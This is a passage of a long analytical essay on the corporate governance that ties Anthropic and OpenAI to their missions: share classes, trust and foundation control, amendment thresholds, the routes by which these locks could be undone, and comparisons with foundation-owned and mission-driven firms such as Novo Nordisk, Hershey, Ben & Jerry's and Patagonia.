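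Those returns suggest that investors need not lose money when founders keep control. The comparison cannot show that founder control caused the gains, because founders of the most sought-after companies are the ones who can demand extra votes. It also measures only shareholder returns, so it gives no reason to expect founders to protect the public.

### What Anthropic told investors about the mission

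On the first page of its *Form S-1*, Anthropic tells buyers that it has a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" and that its directors have to balance shareholders' returns with other interests. An investor who bought shares after reading this would find it hard to complain later that the board had not put profit first.

Anthropic did not promise to put its mission first, and its directors may weigh the mission against profit even in safety and security decisions. OpenAI's early investors had to accept that its mission came first, and its directors must still put the mission first in those decisions.

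Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic's filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz, who read it closely, thinks the company still played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound as much like a normal business as possible. He also concluded that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would adopt the rest of its proposals for pacing AI development only if the whole industry did.

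A company selling shares has an incentive to reassure buyers, so the cautious language does not prove that Anthropic's leaders care less about safety now. But it does affect what investors expect. If they bought shares believing that safety would cost little, a long and expensive halt would probably lower the share price more than if the company had warned them.

Stokel-Walker reported that Kevin Frazier, the University of Texas scholar, could not find an explicit rule in the documents requiring management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The board could still step in under its general authority over the company. But the chief executive normally makes that decision under Anthropic's safety policy, and directors would have to know about the decision before they could seek a different one.

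## By what routes can these locks be undone?

A company can escape a mission lock by amending the documents that create it or by moving its business beyond what those documents cover. It can also disable the lock without changing the documents, by leaving the overseers unable to act. These routes differ mainly in whose agreement the company needs. An amendment usually takes votes from several groups, and outsiders tend to hear about it, whereas a vacant seat may be enough to keep the overseers from acting.

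### How a Delaware company changes its certificate

Only the board can start an amendment to the certificate of incorporation, by approving it and recommending it to shareholders. The amendment then needs a majority of all outstanding votes, unless the certificate sets a higher threshold. If it harms the special rights of one class of shares, it also needs a majority of that class, so a holder who owns the whole class can veto it.

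Giving up PBC status has been easier since 2020, when Delaware stopped requiring two thirds of the votes and began treating the change like any other amendment. Anthropic's co-founders now have a majority of general votes, so they could approve the change on their own if it came to a vote. But they elect only three of the seven directors, so on a full board they would need the support of at least one director chosen by the Trust to put it to a vote. OpenAI Group would need the OpenAI Foundation's written approval, because the foundation must agree to any change in the article that states the company's public benefit.

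### Anthropic's thresholds from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Anthropic described the shareholders' power to change the Trust without its trustees' consent as a "failsafe". It said the required majority would grow as the company gained experience and the stakes rose, but gave no figures. Zach Stein-Perlman obtained the company's certificate of incorporation from Delaware in mid-2024 and quoted the figures in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on his blog, AI Lab Watch.

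| Period | Shareholder votes needed to change the Trust's rights | Other consent needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Until November 2025, under the 2024 certificate | Majorities of the founders' common shares, the Series A shares and the other voting preferred shares; or 75% of all votes | 75% of the board |
| From November 2025, under the same certificate | 75% of the founders' common shares, 50% of the Series A shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares; or 85% of all votes | 75% of the board |
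| September 2026 certificate, for converting the Class T share into ordinary shares | Supermajorities of several share classes | The Trust |
| After the listing | At least a majority of general votes, of which the Class F share casts 50.1% | The Trust, if the change harms its special rights |

The percentages of all votes excluded the Trust's own shares and non-voting preferred shares. The thresholds were set to increase one year after the Trust's power was fully phased in. According to the rule quoted in a comment on LessWrong's copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, that phase-in would be complete eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, or on 24 May 2027 if that came sooner. Anthropic raised money so quickly that the higher thresholds took effect about two and a half years before the latest possible date.

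The route through separate groups gave some small shareholders a lot of power. Anthropic sold 48.6 million Series A shares for $124.6 million in 2021, according to *Anthropic Report* (2024). Until November 2025, the owners of half of those shares, which had originally cost about $62 million, could block that route. Later investors who had put in billions would have needed 75% of all votes to override them.

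After November 2025, two founders could also have blocked the group route if seven founders held equal stakes, because the 75% requirement meant that six had to agree. The exact number depended on a private voting agreement that defined who counted as a founder. Benjamin Mann, an early employee, is not a member of the company that holds the Class F share, but people often call him a co-founder, according to the prospectus as quoted in *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). If Mann counted as a founder and all eight held equal stakes, blocking would have taken three of them.

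The board requirement protected the Trust very little at first. In mid-2024 Anthropic had four directors and the Trust had chosen one of them, so the other three made up exactly the required 75%. On a full board of seven, the same rule would require six votes, including at least three from the four directors the Trust chose. If one of the Trust's seats were empty and the rule counted only serving directors, five votes out of six would be enough, and only two would have to come from directors the Trust chose.

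The September 2026 certificate looks much stronger. According to loops, nobody could convert the Class T share without the Trust's consent. This protection may predate that certificate. In 2024, Stein-Perlman noticed a clause that apparently stopped Anthropic from taking away the Trust's powers while its shares existed, but he doubted his reading because it conflicted with the certificate's rules on amendments.

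A veto over changes to the share offers less protection if shareholders can change the Trust itself. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the trust agreement, the certificate and the main contracts between Anthropic and the Trust all followed the same amendment rules. Under these rules, the trustees and shareholders could agree on a change, or a supermajority of shareholders could make one alone. The trustees and directors could also agree on a change without the shareholders, but only until the trustees gained the right to elect most of the board.

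Since loops found no override in the September certificate, he concluded that any way of dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in October 2026. Shareholders with that power could dissolve the Trust, or change how it chooses trustees, without changing the Class T share it holds. The private voting agreement might also restrict which directors the Trust can appoint.

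### Who could block an amendment now?

If Anthropic's board proposed an amendment and put it to a general vote, the founders' Class F share would cast 50.1% of the votes. The seven founders together also own about 1.68 billion Class A shares, roughly a tenth of the company.

The founders' Class A shares make up about a tenth of the company but carry more than a tenth of the Class A vote, because many of the company's other shares have no vote. Zinner reports that the final prospectus lists stakes of 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google, both of which hold non-voting Class N shares. Together with the public benefit fund and the other business partners, they account for about a third of the company. The founders therefore own about 15% of the Class A shares, which adds roughly 7 percentage points to their vote and brings their total to about 57%.

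The table shows what the founders would need under an ordinary majority rule and, for comparison, under the two percentages from the 2024 certificate.

| Votes needed to pass | Support the founders need from other Class A shares | Could the others pass it without the founders? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 50% | None | No |
| 75% | About 42% | No |
| 85% | About 65% | No |

With an 85% threshold, holders of a little over a third of the other Class A shares could block an amendment the founders wanted. Those shares were worth very roughly $280 billion at the listing price, so blocking an amendment would take many large investors or employees acting together. Amazon and Google, which own 28% of the company, could not help either side.

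The trustees can block an attempt to weaken their powers in two ways. Their directors can refuse to propose it, and the Class T share carries a separate vote on changes that harm its special rights. Employees may also have a say through their Class E shares. Popular AI says these shares vote on "specified protections", while Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed an earlier report that the shares would break ties on some corporate issues.

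If the shareholders' override now counts general votes, the listing also shifted power over it toward the founders. Outside investors could not use the override without the founders, who could use it with enough outside support.

The listing also amended the lock. It let the nominating committee and employees challenge the Trust's choice for one board seat, which reduced the special rights of the Class T share. Delaware law would normally have required the trustees to approve this, so they presumably did. If they did, a high threshold was no obstacle, because the people it protected agreed to the change.

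### Is the Trust powerless?

Stein-Perlman made the best-known case against the Trust in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic had not published how many shareholders it would take to override the trustees or who held the votes, and he took this as a sign that the terms were weak. He objected mainly to the secrecy. He did not think the Trust should have as much power as possible, and he accepted that another group might need to intervene if the trustees acted illegitimately.

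The certificate clarified part of this. Stein-Perlman thought the thresholds were fairly low until November 2025, but he found no major problem in it and became slightly less worried. After looking into who owned which shares, he tentatively judged the thresholds reasonable.

The largest investors also had less power than the size of their investments suggested. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME in 2024 that Amazon and Google held no voting shares and would not count towards any supermajority. Holders of the Series B shares, many of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had originally bought, would not count either. These exclusions made it harder for the biggest backers to remove the Trust, but also meant that fewer people had to agree to its removal. There were 87.4 million excluded Series B shares, nearly twice as many as in Series A.

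Stein-Perlman had also worried that the company and some long-standing shareholders could easily take control of the Trust through their right to enforce it. He later wrote under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that an independent person had told him this right was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. He had not verified that. It is only partly reassuring, because the rules require the trustees to make sure Anthropic balances its mission with shareholders' returns, and a shareholder could claim that a long halt broke those rules.

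The later documents do not support the claim that shareholders could easily override the Trust. By September 2026 the trustees had a veto over the conversion of their share, and after November no group of outside investors could outvote the founders. Stein-Perlman was right, though, that the certificate could not settle the question while the trust agreement stayed private. The danger he described also now comes partly from the founders instead of investors, since the founders have more votes and deal with the trustees regularly.

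### What would end the OpenAI Foundation's control?

OpenAI Group also has Class N shares, but their purpose is the opposite of Anthropic's. The foundation holds these shares, which carry the right to appoint directors. Under its agreement with the California Attorney General, the foundation keeps control for as long as it holds them, and only its own board can give them up. The agreement sets no minimum for how much of the company the foundation must own.

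Shareholders and company executives therefore cannot take control away from the foundation by outvoting it. Its approval is necessary for any change to the certificate that would "disproportionately and adversely affect" its rights as the Class N holder. But a change that affected every shareholder equally might not need its approval. For example, the company could amend its certificate to let the chief executive make certain decisions without the board. The foundation would still appoint every director, but the directors would control fewer decisions.

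The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before major changes, including moving either headquarters out of the state. The agreement does not separately list a voluntary surrender of the Class N shares, but that would be hard to describe as anything but a change of control, which requires notice.

The notice matters because the foundation's consent is a weak check on management. The two boards overlap so heavily that nearly the same people could propose and approve a change. The attorneys general, not the nonprofit's board, stopped the 2024 plan to end nonprofit control.

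A stock market listing could undo these terms, because companies usually adopt a new certificate when they go public. Not For Private Gain cited reports that OpenAI planned to list in 2027 or sooner, and asked the company to confirm that the Class N powers and the Safety and Security Committee's approval right would survive. The approval right comes from a contract, so the foundation could lose it even while keeping its Class N shares. The foundation must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but the agreement doesn't specify how many days in advance.

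A listing would also lower the stake that shareholders need to sue OpenAI Group's directors under PBC law, as it did at Anthropic, though most shareholders would probably care more about returns than safety.

### Going around the documents

A merger can undo a lock that is protected against amendment. Delaware courts have long treated mergers and amendments separately, so a class of shares that can veto an amendment may have no say when the company merges into another one whose certificate leaves that class out. Lawyers close this gap by mentioning mergers in the veto itself. In OpenAI's agreement, the foundation's veto covers changes to its rights "by way of merger or otherwise".

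Anthropic's trustees have another defence, because the board must approve a merger before shareholders vote. The founders could win the shareholder vote on their own, but they would need a fourth director's support to get the board's approval. If one of the Trust's seats were empty, the board could split three to three, and the chief executive might be able to break the tie. A court would probably examine such a deal closely if the founders stood on both sides of it.

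The trustees may also get too little warning. The 2024 certificate required Anthropic to give the Trust five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock with at least half of the voting power. OpenAI must give the attorney general more than four times as much notice. Even well-prepared trustees might need all five days to change the board's decision. AI Lab Watch suggested lowering the threshold to 2% of the votes, but acknowledged that the burden on the company was unclear.

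A company could also move its legal home to another state, which might have weaker rules for public benefit corporations or give courts less power to review directors' decisions. A Delaware company can generally do this with the approval of its board and a majority of its votes, as Tesla did when it moved to Texas in 2024. Anthropic's founders have enough votes for such a move, so the outcome would again depend largely on the Trust's directors. California's agreement with OpenAI requires notice if a headquarters leaves California, but it does not specifically mention reincorporating elsewhere.

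A company can also bypass a lock without amending its certificate, by selling or licensing its technology. A company needs a shareholder vote to sell substantially all of its assets, but its board can usually license a model without one. Anthropic must notify the Trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model, which at least gives the trustees time to object. OpenAI Group needs the foundation's approval to sell material assets, but a licence may not count as a sale.

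OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees the foundation and its "controlled affiliates", which do not include Microsoft or a joint venture in which OpenAI holds only a minority stake. If OpenAI gave such a partner a model and the right to develop it further, the committee could set conditions beforehand but would probably have no authority over the partner's later decisions.

No document can stop employees from leaving together, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. Their new company would have to replace the old one's models, computers and contracts, which is difficult without a rich partner such as Microsoft. With such a partner, leaving may be faster than any amendment to the company's governing documents.

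### Draining a lock

Overseers can lose their influence without any change to their legal rights. The Trust lost its board majority when Jay Kreps resigned and nobody filled his seat. An unintended vacancy has the same effect as a deliberate one, and there is no evidence that anyone left this seat empty to weaken the Trust.

Deadlines seem to help get board seats filled. OpenAI went ten months without appointing a second director who sat only on the foundation's board, then appointed one shortly before its one-year limit. A similar rule could require the Trust to fill a board seat within, say, 60 days, or let its remaining directors cast the missing vote until it did.

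A company can also get around a lock if its overseers are unlikely to object. Anthropic's trustees choose their successors by majority vote and can renew one another's one-year terms indefinitely, according to Zinner. They must first notify the board's nominating committee, on which Daniela Amodei sits. The committee has no veto over trustees, but early notice gives management a chance to argue against a candidate before the name is public. Trustees who want to stay on good terms with the company might drop someone it dislikes, and the minutes would show nothing that looked like an attack on the Trust.

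Overseers who receive too little information may approve almost anything, even if nobody deliberately withholds it from them. Before the Hugging Face attack, the early warnings did not reach even the people leading OpenAI's response.

A company can also weaken its overseers by changing the standard they apply. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which remains in force, commits the company to stop further development of any model that reaches a critical level of ability in an area the framework covers. Not For Private Gain reports finding no such commitment in the Frontier Governance Framework, the narrower policy that California can enforce with fines. The older policy also provides for outside testing, while the newer one says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input.

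The mission can change meaning in the same way. If Anthropic's directors decide before every release that "responsible" development means staying ahead of less careful rivals, the purpose no longer rules anything out.

Large contracts can narrow the overseers' choices too. Zinner reported that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Its suppliers have rights over when it can draw financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner found no sign that any supplier had used these rights to pressure Anthropic. Still, directors would find it harder to vote for a long halt if the company needed revenue from new models to pay its bills.

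Draining is difficult to fight in court because there may be no single decision to challenge. An attorney general can object to a proposed merger, and a shareholder can vote against an amendment, but a vacancy, a report with little detail and a slightly weaker policy each have innocent explanations. An outsider may need several years of records to see a pattern.

### Why leave an exit at all?

If nobody can change a lock, nobody can fix mistakes in its design. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and was not ready to recommend it to other companies. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, with the shareholders' override as a last resort. If the original trustees had proved reckless or incompetent, a Trust without an override could have kept choosing similar people forever.

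Amendments can also strengthen a lock. For instance, Anthropic would probably have to change its certificate or its agreement with the trustees to give the Trust direct authority to halt a model. The company's founders wrote the first version of the arrangement in 2021, before ChatGPT and long before AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Rules that suited a small research company could easily be wrong for one worth more than a trillion dollars.

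A company might sometimes need a way out of these locks to serve its mission. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to help a careful rival that is close to building AGI. Keeping that promise could mean transferring staff and technology or even merging, and a rule against all such deals would rule out both.

The objection is that the people most likely to use an exit are those with the most to gain from it. Many shareholders would benefit if Anthropic dropped a costly safety measure, and raising the threshold from 75% to 85% does little to prevent this if nearly all of them want it dropped. A high threshold requires more shareholders to agree, but it doesn't require any of them to have a reason to protect the mission.

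Requiring consent from people with different interests probably protects a mission better than requiring a larger majority. The 2024 certificate partly did this by counting founders and different groups of investors separately, although all of them owned shares. OpenAI's agreement adds an official who owns no shares. An even better rule would let a company strengthen its overseers by an ordinary vote but make it publish its reasons and wait several months before weakening them.

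The timing of Anthropic's listing happened to create something close to a waiting period. The company publicly filed the terms of its new structure on 26 October 2026 and completed the listing 25 days later, slightly longer than the 21 days' notice that OpenAI must give California. Outsiders had time to study and criticise the changes, but no official was responsible for deciding whether the mission would be worse off.

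## Have similar locks lasted at other companies?

Anthropic's Trust dates from 2023 and OpenAI's present structure from 2025, so both are too new to show whether a mission lock lasts for decades. Outside AI, foundations in Northern Europe have controlled some businesses through similar arrangements for generations, and those businesses have tended to outlive others. Locks that require an owner to give up money or control have been harder to keep in place.

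### Companies owned by foundations

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls a business and usually exists mainly to preserve it. The founder irrevocably gives it the shares. Nobody owns the foundation, so nobody can demand dividends from it or profit by selling it. Carlsberg, Bosch and Rolex have owners of this kind. The structure is especially common in Denmark (Thomsen 2018, *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*).

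*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) has the most detailed comparison of how long these companies last. It followed 394 Danish companies controlled by foundations, excluding financial firms and very small ones, from 2003 to 2012, and compared them with about 50,000 other Danish companies in any given year.

| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
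| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of employees | 817 | 38 |
| Companies that closed or merged into another | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Share of assets paid for with owners' money, not debt | 52% | 42% |
| Estimated chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Companies alive at age 30 that had gone by age 60 | 30% | 80% |

These raw figures overstate the advantage of foundation ownership, because foundation-owned companies are much larger and large companies fail less often. But the differences in closures, mergers and debt remained after the researchers adjusted for size, profitability and industry. The largest owner's stake also changed less over time in foundation-owned companies.

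The results were weaker when foundation-owned companies were compared with companies in which a family held at least 5%. Foundations were still steadier owners than families, but their companies were not clearly less likely to close or merge. Part of the advantage may therefore come from having a committed owner of either kind.

Foundations kept their ownership stable without tolerating bad management. Executives generally left foundation-owned companies less often than other companies, but that difference disappeared after a year of losses.

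The study did not test whether foundation-owned companies make more money, but it cites earlier research suggesting that they can compete successfully with other companies. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* found that they performed somewhat worse financially than similar family firms. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, found that Danish companies did better when there was more distance between the foundation's leaders and the company's. That is a reason to worry about OpenAI, where most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

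### Were these companies stable already?

A founder usually sets up a foundation late in life or through a will, often about 30 years after starting the company. By then the company has survived the years in which most young firms fail. Companies that collapsed earlier never joined the foundation-owned group, which explains part of the gap at age 40.

Comparing only companies that reached age 30 removes this head start, and the gap is still large. But the founder's choice could still explain part of it. Someone with a profitable business and no willing heir has good reason to leave it to a foundation, while someone whose company needs rescuing will probably have to sell. Thomsen and colleagues think it very likely that founders choose foundations for companies already suited to foundation ownership. To separate the effect of that choice from the effect of the ownership itself, researchers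 would need something that pushed some founders towards foundations for reasons unrelated to their companies, such as a change in tax law.

The researchers also had financial ties to their subject. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in a correction, *Corrigendum*, that nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had helped to fund the project. This makes independent replication desirable, although the figures come from official registers and company accounts that others can check.

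The study measured whether companies survived, not whether they kept their missions, which is a bigger problem for the comparison with AI. The mission of most industrial foundations is to preserve the company, so for them the two are nearly the same. But OpenAI or Anthropic could give up on safety, prosper for a century, and still count as a success by this measure.

### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces a board

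Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, is listed on the stock market but controlled by a foundation. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the company through a holding company but has about 77% of the votes. The foundation's articles forbid it to sell the shares that carry the extra votes.

In 2025 the foundation used this power. Novo Nordisk was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak. The company announced in May that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. The foundation then wanted a faster and wider change of directors than the board would accept. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced that they would step down. Shareholders elected the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to lead the board in November. Sørensen had been the company's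 chief executive until 2016.

Voting control held at Novo Nordisk, where the foundation used it to get the board it wanted in less than a month, without help from a court or an official. OpenAI's nonprofit board had comparable legal power in 2023 but could not make its decision last a week. One difference is that Novo Nordisk's staff and suppliers had no rival company offering to take in the whole business.

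But the foundation was trying to make Novo Nordisk more competitive, and other investors also wanted the company to recover. The two sides disagreed about how to achieve this, but neither had to give up profit for the mission. The foundation also put one person in charge of both its own board and the company's, which reduced the distance between them that Hansmann and Thomsen associated with better results.

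### Hershey's trustees try to sell

At the chocolate maker Hershey, the overseers themselves wanted to give up control. Its founder, Milton Hershey, left his shares to a trust that supports a school for disadvantaged children. In 2002 the trust held about 31% of the company's shares and 77% of its votes. More than half of the trust's money was in Hershey, so the trustees decided to sell and spread the risk. The chewing-gum company Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion for the business.

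Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, asked a court to stop the sale because it could harm the town around the factory. The court temporarily blocked the sale in September, and the trustees then voted 10 to 7 to abandon the plan. Pennsylvania soon passed a law that made a future sale harder, and the trust still controls Hershey.

Outside enforcement worked here, much as it did when attorneys general intervened at OpenAI. The trustees had no personal stake and controlled the votes, but neither safeguard kept the company independent, because the trustees themselves wanted to sell.

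It is less clear that Fisher protected the trust's mission, which was to support the school. Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the planned sale and fell to $65 after the trustees dropped it. A sale might have left the school richer and more financially secure. But Fisher was running for governor at the time, and many voters cared more about jobs in the town than about the trust's investments, so he may have been enforcing something other than the trust's stated purpose.

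### Contract rights at Ben & Jerry's

Unilever bought the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and promised to preserve its social mission. The merger agreement gave an independent board "primary responsibility" for that mission and the brand's integrity. According to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's court brief, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the board could stop the chief executive from launching products, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark. This power resembles the authority to halt an AI model.

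The agreement also tried to make the board permanent. The brief quotes Unilever's former chief counsel as saying, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The independent directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could remove one only if a majority of them asked for it in writing.

The arrangement worked for about twenty years. According to the brief, the board kept a Vermont factory from closing and resisted cheaper ingredients. Unilever also paid for the separate Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which could support the company's critics. The foundation funded Migrant Justice, a farmworkers' group, while the group was considering a boycott of Ben & Jerry's (*Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum*, Vermont Business Magazine, 2026).

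The relationship broke down after Ben & Jerry's decided in 2021 to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. In 2022, without the independent board's consent, Unilever sold the local rights to the brand to a distributor that would continue the sales. The board sued and settled that December. The board had the authority to decide on the boycott, but a judge in a separate shareholder case found that Unilever had kept operational control over whether to carry it out, according to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*.

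The independent directors sued again in November 2024. They accused Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza and, later, of blocking criticism of Donald Trump. Unilever denied censoring the company.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within days Magnum introduced new rules about who could serve as an independent director, including a nine-year limit that also counted past service. It used the rules to force out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The directors had not asked for this in writing, but Magnum treated them as ineligible instead of formally removing them. The directors argue in their brief that this distinction makes no difference.

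Jesse Fried had described these directors as hard to remove, but Magnum removed them in about a week. The legality of what it did is still in dispute.

Magnum says it was correcting bad governance. It alleges that Mittal was abusive and created a toxic culture, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation and says they tried to discredit her for supporting Palestinian rights. Magnum also says an audit found conflicts of interest at the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, including grants to organisations where trustees held senior positions. The foundation says in its brief that the audit found no wrongdoing and that the owner never handed over the report. If Magnum is right, the case also shows why a company might need a way to remove its overseers.

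In August 2026, a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He listed the board's powers in his ruling and concluded that they "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's", as quoted in DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue payments promised in the 2022 settlement.

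Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen told Wells-Spackman that the company had added the directors improperly (*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). A spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. The old foundation has lost its funding and office, and expects to suspend operations on 31 December 2026 unless it wins in court.

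The dispute has not visibly hurt the business. Magnum reported that Ben & Jerry's sales grew more than 9% in the third quarter (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*). An owner that expected to lose customers over the dispute would have had a commercial reason to back down.

The board's authority over products and its entrenched provisions held while the owner was willing to respect them, and attempts to enforce them from outside have mostly failed so far. The main weakness was that Unilever, and later Magnum, owned all the shares. The independent directors had only contractual promises, and the contract did not clearly let them enforce most of these on the company's behalf.

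Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation are better placed because they hold voting shares. Under Delaware law, a shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to decide whether a director was validly elected. Delaware also lets a company's bylaws set qualifications for directors, so a hostile board could try something like Magnum's term limit. But the trustees could fill the three seats they control outright with people who met the new rules. OpenAI's safety committee is closer to the Ben & Jerry's board because its approval right comes from a contract. However, the foundation and California's attorney general can also defend that right.

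### Patagonia's votes without money

Patagonia's founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave away the outdoor clothing company in September 2022, when it was worth about $3 billion. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting shares, which made up 2% of the company. The Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that works on climate change and conservation, received the other 98% in nonvoting shares. It also gets the profits that Patagonia does not reinvest, about $100 million a year when the family announced the plan.

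The trust, like Anthropic's, separates votes from money. The main difference is that nobody outside Patagonia holds shares for personal profit, so no investor can offer the trustees a higher return for changing course or sue them for neglecting returns. Holdfast benefits from higher profits, but it has no vote and is supposed to spend the money on the same cause.

The separation has held so far, but it hasn't been tested much. The trust is only four years old, the family and its advisers chose how to run it, and enforcement depends largely on the same circle of people. A harder test will come when trustees who never worked with Chouinard have to decide whether to accept lower sales for the sake of the environment.

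### Etsy had little to break

Etsy, an online marketplace known for handmade goods, relied on a much weaker commitment. In 2012 it became a certified B Corp, a label the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. Certification is voluntary and, unlike PBC status, does not change a company's legal form. But to keep the label, Delaware companies eventually had to become PBCs, and for Etsy that would have taken a shareholder vote.

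Etsy listed on the stock market in 2015. In 2017 a hedge fund with about 2% of the shares publicly criticised its spending, and other investment firms bought stakes. The board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, in May, and Etsy cut more than a fifth of its staff. Later that year the company decided not to become a PBC and gave up its certification. The share price nearly doubled between May and the end of the year.

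B Lab could take away the label but had no power over Etsy's directors. The case fits the theory of amoral drift well, since the board changed course under pressure from investors who never needed to take over the company. After the change, Etsy could still make social commitments that cost little compared with its revenue. In 2019, for example, it began paying to offset the carbon emissions from all its deliveries.

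Anthropic is much better protected against this kind of campaign, because its founders can outvote public shareholders.

### Capital and the cost of stopping

Most successful foundation-owned companies did not have to raise nearly as much money as frontier AI companies do. Thomsen and colleagues write that a company suited to foundation ownership needs enough cash flow to pay for much of its own growth. Foundations are reluctant to dilute their control, which can make outside money expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic still depend heavily on outside money. The Danish survival figures therefore give little reason to expect either company's structure to last, at least until the company can pay for its growth from its own revenue.

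But investors will accept very little voting power if they expect a good return. Novo Nordisk's outside shareholders have done so for decades, and buyers of Anthropic's shares did the same in November 2026.

These companies' missions also seldom required them to stop selling what they were known for. A Danish foundation can usually preserve its company by running it well, and Patagonia can help the environment while selling jackets. Ben & Jerry's came closest to a halt when its board tried to stop sales in one small market, but its owner wouldn't accept even that.

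An AI company's mission may require it to delay its main product. On 30 November 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision. None of the older companies provides a good precedent for overseers imposing such a delay on a chief executive who opposed it.

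These decisions also differ in speed. Industrial foundations are patient owners, and a Danish company can recover from a bad decade under one, but OpenAI's board had only five days in 2023 to handle the crisis that followed its firing of Sam Altman.

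## To whom do unelected trustees answer?

A mission lock takes power from a company's owners and gives it to people who do not depend on them. At Anthropic and OpenAI those people also choose their own successors, so the public has no vote on who they are. This raises questions of accountability (who can question, sue or remove an overseer) and legitimacy (why these people should hold the power at all). Overseers could have either one without the other. For example, if the founders' friends ran Anthropic's Trust and any citizen could sue them, they would be accountable, but it would be hard to explain why they had the job.

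Anthropic's trustees answer mainly to one another, the company and large shareholders, while the OpenAI Foundation's directors answer mainly to two state attorneys general. Neither group has much claim to represent the public, though the same is true of the founders and investors who would otherwise choose the companies' directors.

### Who can hold Anthropic's trustees to their purpose?

Anthropic's trustees face re-election every year, but only the other trustees vote. A trustee who neglects the mission can stay as long as two or three colleagues keep voting for them.

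Morley and colleagues explained in 2023 that the company and some long-standing shareholders can also enforce the Trust in court. The public and the attorney general have no such role.

The trust agreement was private for three years, so outsiders could not check these terms. In early October 2026, loops pointed out that the Trust did not have to make any public filings and called on Anthropic to publish the agreement. Anthropic did so on 26 October, when it filed its listing document. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists the trust and founder agreements among the 33 exhibits. Critics can now read the trustees' position in the agreement instead of inferring it from the certificate of incorporation, but the agreement does not show how the trustees have used their powers.

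Shareholders' power to end the Trust also makes the trustees accountable. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Jesse Fried expected the trustees to back off if investors strongly opposed their plans. But this makes the trustees answer to people whose shares may lose value if a model is released late.

The listing has since given the founders a majority of general votes. Rijo found that two charities had also given Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, irrevocable proxies, which let him vote their shares. A charity might have been more willing than an investment fund to side with the trustees against management.

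The Trust made most of the company's directors answerable to someone other than shareholders, as Anthropic intended. But the public has no more power over the trustees than it had over the directors.

### A charity's directors and two elected officials

The OpenAI Foundation's directors also fill their own vacancies, and no shareholder can vote them out. But because they run a charity, the attorneys general of California and Delaware can take them to court. California's attorney general also has a right to regular meetings with them and to notice of major changes.

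Voters in both states elect their attorney general, so the public has some indirect influence over the foundation. That influence is very limited, because few people choose an attorney general based on the candidate's views on AI, and the two states contain about 0.5% of the world's population, while the charity is meant to benefit all of humanity.

The attorneys general can enforce the 2025 agreement with OpenAI, but they can also agree to relax it. Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement because the company's structure made a stock market listing difficult. The officials might then have to choose between protecting the mission and helping a large local employer raise money.

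Private lawsuits have achieved less. Gioino reported that a federal jury ruled against Elon Musk on 18 May 2026. The case did make directors answer questions under oath.

At least two people who own no shares can sue the directors of OpenAI's foundation, which makes those directors more accountable than Anthropic's trustees. The trustees are more independent of the company they oversee, because they do not sit on its board, while most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group.

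### What the overseers disclose

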